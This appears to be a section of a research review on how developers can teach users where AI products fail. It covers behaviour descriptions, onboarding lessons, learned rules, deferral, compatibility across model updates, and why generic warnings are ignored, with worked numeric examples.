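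The gap between what developers know and what users believe is probably widest where a developer has measured a weakness but not published the results. A developer that has broken down its test results by topic knows the score for each one. If it doesn't publish the breakdown, users have to learn from experience, and the experiments suggest that this is slow even with immediate feedback. Kelly and colleagues' participants still had the topics wrong after seeing 16 results.

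Developers may know little more than users about weak domains that nobody has measured. In the room-recognition experiment, for instance, most practitioners overlooked the mismatch between the training pictures and real use. Sometimes users know more than developers, as the Indian rangers did about poaching.

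## Teaching users a product's limits

A developer or deployer that knows where an AI product performs poorly can save users from slowly discovering this themselves. It can show a message in those cases, train users before they start, or change the product so that users don't have to remember the limit. Most of the experiments used paid online workers, and the results vary a good deal by task.

### Messages on individual cases

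A behaviour description is a short statement of how a model performs on one kind of case, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested these descriptions with 225 people in three domains: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. In each domain, a third of the participants worked alone, a third saw a simulated AI's answers, and the rest saw both the answers and a behaviour description whenever a case belonged to one of two kinds of case that the AI handled poorly.

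Each participant judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, 2 of the 5 in one weak domain and 1 of the 5 in the other. A program could easily recognise the weak domains, which included reviews of fewer than 50 words and pictures of two similar woodpeckers.

On the reviews and the birds, participants who had the AI and the descriptions did better than people working alone. The 95% interval for the gain was 6 to 22 percentage points on the reviews and 0 to 16 points on the birds. On the birds, they also did better than the AI alone. On the satellite images there was no significant difference, probably because people already got about 90% right without help and the AI got only 73%.

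These gains are the combined effect of the AI and the messages. People who had both did not do significantly better overall in any domain than people who had only the AI. The best evidence for the messages themselves comes from the woodpeckers, where people who saw only the AI's answers did worse than people working alone, and adding the messages removed that loss.

In the review task, the messages did not help people with the flagged reviews. A review is either genuine or fake, so a participant who reversed the AI's answer on every flagged review and accepted the rest would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%. Participants averaged less than the AI's 73%. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants didn't know what to do with an answer that was probably wrong, and they recommend using the messages to tell people how to correct the AI as well as when.

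The descriptions also did not significantly change how much participants said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it. A deployer therefore can't judge such messages by asking users whether they like them.

### Lessons before first use

Training can teach users a product's limits through chosen examples instead of statements. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) describes a program that picks the examples. For each practice case, the program works out whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. It then adds examples one at a time, each time choosing the one that would prevent the most errors if the person applied its lesson to all similar cases.

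The test used questions about passages from Wikipedia and a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. In each of nine lessons, participants answered a question, saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and compared two related examples that called for opposite decisions. They then wrote a rule in their own words, such as "AI is good at" followed by a topic.

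Only 25 of the 50 people who took these lessons wrote accurate rules, even though the AI's errors were tidier than those of most real products. Those 25 scored about nine points higher out of 100 than the other 25, but they may have been more careful to begin with, so the lessons don't necessarily explain the difference. The whole trained group scored 58.2, almost the same as the untrained group's 57.6, though the untrained group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers during the test.

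Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, had software write the rules. It searches for a group of similar cases, *N*, in which people rely on the AI too much or too little, and measures what a rule would gain:

G(N) = Σ (loss from people's current decisions − loss if they followed the rule)

If people make 30 errors on a group of 100 pictures and would make 18 by always accepting the AI's answer, the gain is 12 fewer errors. A language model then describes the group. The software looks for pictures outside the group that fit the description and pictures inside it that don't, and the language model uses them to revise the description. In one example, the first description was motorways at night. After the software found a busy city street outside the group, the model added that the road was uncongested.

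The researchers tested teaching the rules before the task, showing them as advice on individual cases, and doing both. One task was to find traffic lights in blurred pictures, and the other was to answer exam questions with help from GPT-3.5.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
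| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI and advice | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI and advice, after lessons | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Only the lessons on traffic lights brought a statistically significant gain over having the AI without lessons. The researchers suggest that lessons brought no such gain on the exam because GPT-3.5's explanations often already indicated uncertainty.

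Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. Someone may recognize that the model will fail on a statistics question and still not know the answer, so exam accuracy can fail to reflect what the person learned. The researchers reused the lessons with 20 people and asked them only whether they would use the AI for each question. After the lessons, 18 of the 20 made better choices, and the average improvement was large.

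This is encouraging, but participants saw the same 20 questions before and after training, and the study had no untrained comparison group. The participants were also doctoral students in language technology and their friends, because pilot tests with online workers had produced mostly unusable answers.

General education about AI seems a poor substitute for lessons about a particular product. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Doctors whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those who got correct suggestions. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

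### Limits built into the product

Software can enforce a limit that a busy user might forget. In the scanner example, the AI correctly reads 30 of 50 scans from the older machine and 48 of 50 from the newer one. If the scan files record which machine was used, the product can refuse older scans or send them straight to a radiographer. If radiographers read 90% of those scans correctly, the hospital gets 93 of 100 scans right instead of 78, but radiographers have to read 50 scans themselves.

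The software can also choose, case by case, whether the AI or the person should decide. In a method called learning to defer, a second model estimates which of them is more likely to be right and sends the case there. Abstention is a simpler version that usually relies on the AI's own confidence.

Mozannar and colleagues give several reasons to teach people a model's limits instead of having a router decide who handles each case. Laws or rules on accountability may forbid a machine from making the final decision. A router trained on past cases could also miss a change in a doctor's accuracy on a crowded day, or something the doctor knows about the patient that isn't in the record. These objections matter less for a simple block on scans from one machine, because it doesn't require estimating anyone's accuracy on a particular day.

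A warning at the moment of risk leaves the decision with the user. The results in the table above give little reason to expect such warnings to help much. People who got advice on the exam questions were about 5 points less accurate than those with the AI alone and took six seconds longer per question. But that advice came from rules learned by software, some of which may have been poor. Cabrera and colleagues' messages were accurate because they had built the weaknesses into their simulated AI.

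Warnings can also concern the answer itself. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of how people respond to AI errors, distinguishes cues about the kind of question from cues in the output. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested cues in the output with 308 people. Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. A user can notice a contradiction without knowing the model's weak domains, but many wrong answers contain none.

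Companies have a commercial reason to leave warnings out. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, O'Donnell quotes the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who thinks dropping medical disclaimers may be a way to win users' trust and increase use.

### Steering around a planted failure

People who understand a failure can sometimes prevent it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment from the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Players of the strategy game StarCraft 2 defended a base with two groups of soldiers and could hand one group to an AI helper. The researchers made the helper fail in set situations, which made up about a third of the attacks. For example, it stopped shooting and walked towards the enemy if an enemy was in the bottom left of the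 map and the player had an odd number of soldiers.

Players then studied replays with explanations of what the helper had done and which conditions had led to it. Afterwards they predicted its behaviour better, made better decisions about when to use it, and scored higher. Many also changed the situation to suit the helper, for instance by positioning their own soldiers to draw enemies out of the bottom left. The researchers found no significant improvement without the explanations.

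The teaching took a lot of effort. Players read explanations aloud and discussed contrasting examples of good and bad play. Some still rejected a correct explanation because no human would fail that way. One said the helper was "scared of the big enemies". An earlier version of the experiment had little success because the game and the AI were too complicated to explain in about an hour.

Druce and colleagues conclude that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may work better with a person than a more capable one. Suppose model A is right on 90 of 100 cases, and its errors follow no visible pattern. Model B is right on only 80, but its 20 errors make up one recognisable group. A person who is right 95% of the time can check only 20 cases. The team would get 99 cases right on average with B, because the person can check the weak group, but 91 with A, because the person has to pick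 cases at random.

B loses its advantage if people can't recognise the weak group. Someone who recognises only half of it and checks only those ten cases gets 89.5 right on average, fewer than A gets with no checking.

The StarCraft experiment didn't compare a simple helper with a more capable one, so the conclusion remains a suggestion. Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game supports part of it, because players scored higher when the AI's errors followed a single pattern. But a capable model can have simple errors too. A developer could keep model A and switch it off wherever its errors are common and easy to describe.

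### Knowledge that expires with an update

What a user has correctly learned about a model's limits can become wrong when the developer changes the model. Bansal and colleagues describe a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will return to hospital after discharge. The model is right 95% of the time, and the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98%, but the errors it introduces are all in elderly patients.

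They propose a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right:

C = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model got right)

Invented numbers for the doctor's patients show how it works.

| Patients | Old model right | New model right | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 elderly | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| 800 others | 750 | 800 | 100% |
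| All 1,000 | 950 | 980 | 97.9% |

The doctor now accepts 20 wrong answers about elderly patients, where there used to be none, and wastes time checking the answers about other patients. The overall compatibility score is 97.9%, which looks excellent but is the lowest possible for a new model that makes only 20 errors. Compatibility is an average, like accuracy, so a developer has to calculate it separately for each domain where users have learned to trust the model.

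Developers can train for compatibility by adding a penalty for new errors:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old model got right

A larger λ keeps more of the old model's correct answers. When Bansal and colleagues tried this on predictions of reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, they could raise compatibility somewhat with little loss of accuracy, but further increases reduced accuracy more.

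Language models have the same problem. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flips on many tasks, meaning cases that the old version of an open model got right and the new version got wrong. Flips were more common when the update brought only a small improvement. A special training step reduced them and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

Users may not know that a product has changed. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) warns that they may defer to a new version simply because it is the latest. Cabrera and colleagues suggest sending out new behaviour descriptions with every update. Limits built into the product also need review with each update, because a block on older scans only denies users useful results once a new model reads those scans well.

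### Warnings that people ignore

The objection that people ignore warnings is right about the most common kind. In a randomised trial, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) found that, in the words of their title, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that people may stop noticing a disclaimer they see on every answer, or may take it as a sign of honesty and trust the product more.

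More detail about a model's limits doesn't necessarily help users. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) gave 418 people in the UK one of five introductions to a skin-cancer model before they rated its predictions for 15 lesions. One introduction showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the prediction a great deal. Compared with an introduction without examples, it changed ratings of individual predictions inconsistently and had no reliable effect on overall trust in the system. Participants had little way to use this warning, because they weren't told which of the 15 predictions would change if the picture were brighter.

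The researchers also report that the set of lesions a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust was from the model's performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. Much of this difference comes from the measure, because someone who gave every set the same rating would be closer to the model's performance for some sets than for others. The set and the introduction explained similar shares of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, 6.4% and 5.4%.

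The woodpecker result and Kim and colleagues' experiment suggest that warnings work better when they appear only in doubtful cases and give the user something to check or correct. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether people would still notice such warnings after months of use.

### Domains that people cannot recognise

A user who remembers a warning may still apply it to the wrong cases. Stringham and colleagues broke down their participants' choices by subject.

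| Subject | Correct choices before lessons | Correct choices after lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The lessons named nearly all the subjects in which people improved. In the subjects where they got worse, people seem to have matched questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply. Only 20 questions covered all the subjects, so each subject's figure depends on very few questions, but the declines are too large to dismiss.

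Teachers can reduce this problem by naming domains in the words users would choose themselves and by including practice cases just outside each domain. Better still, software can identify which cases belong to a domain when the domain depends on something measurable, such as review length or scanner type. It can't do this reliably for a domain like "questions that need common sense", so users must rely on their own judgement there.

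### Lists that grow too long

Nobody can memorise hundreds of exceptions, so someone has to choose which ones to teach. Stringham and colleagues propose two measures:

coverage = errors in the group / all errors

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

In the developer's test of the scan reader, scans from the older machine account for 160 of the 500 errors, a coverage of 32%. The scan reader got 160 of these scans wrong and 240 right, an error ratio of 0.67. A broad group such as "difficult scans" might have higher coverage, but it would include so many correct answers that the warning would be of little use.

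The researchers applied these measures to school mathematics problems sorted into 49 skills, and counted a skill as worth teaching if the error ratio was at least 0.5, which means at least one answer in three is wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, with 11.2% of its errors. (The count leaves out one skill with 0% accuracy, which would belong on any real list.)

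The list for the better model is short enough to remember, but a user who followed it perfectly would still get no warning about almost 89% of the errors. A lower threshold would cover more errors but also add skills to the list and make people reject more right answers. Both models are old, and nobody appears to have repeated the count on current ones. If the pattern holds, lists of weak domains will become easier to teach as models improve, but will prevent a smaller share of the remaining errors.
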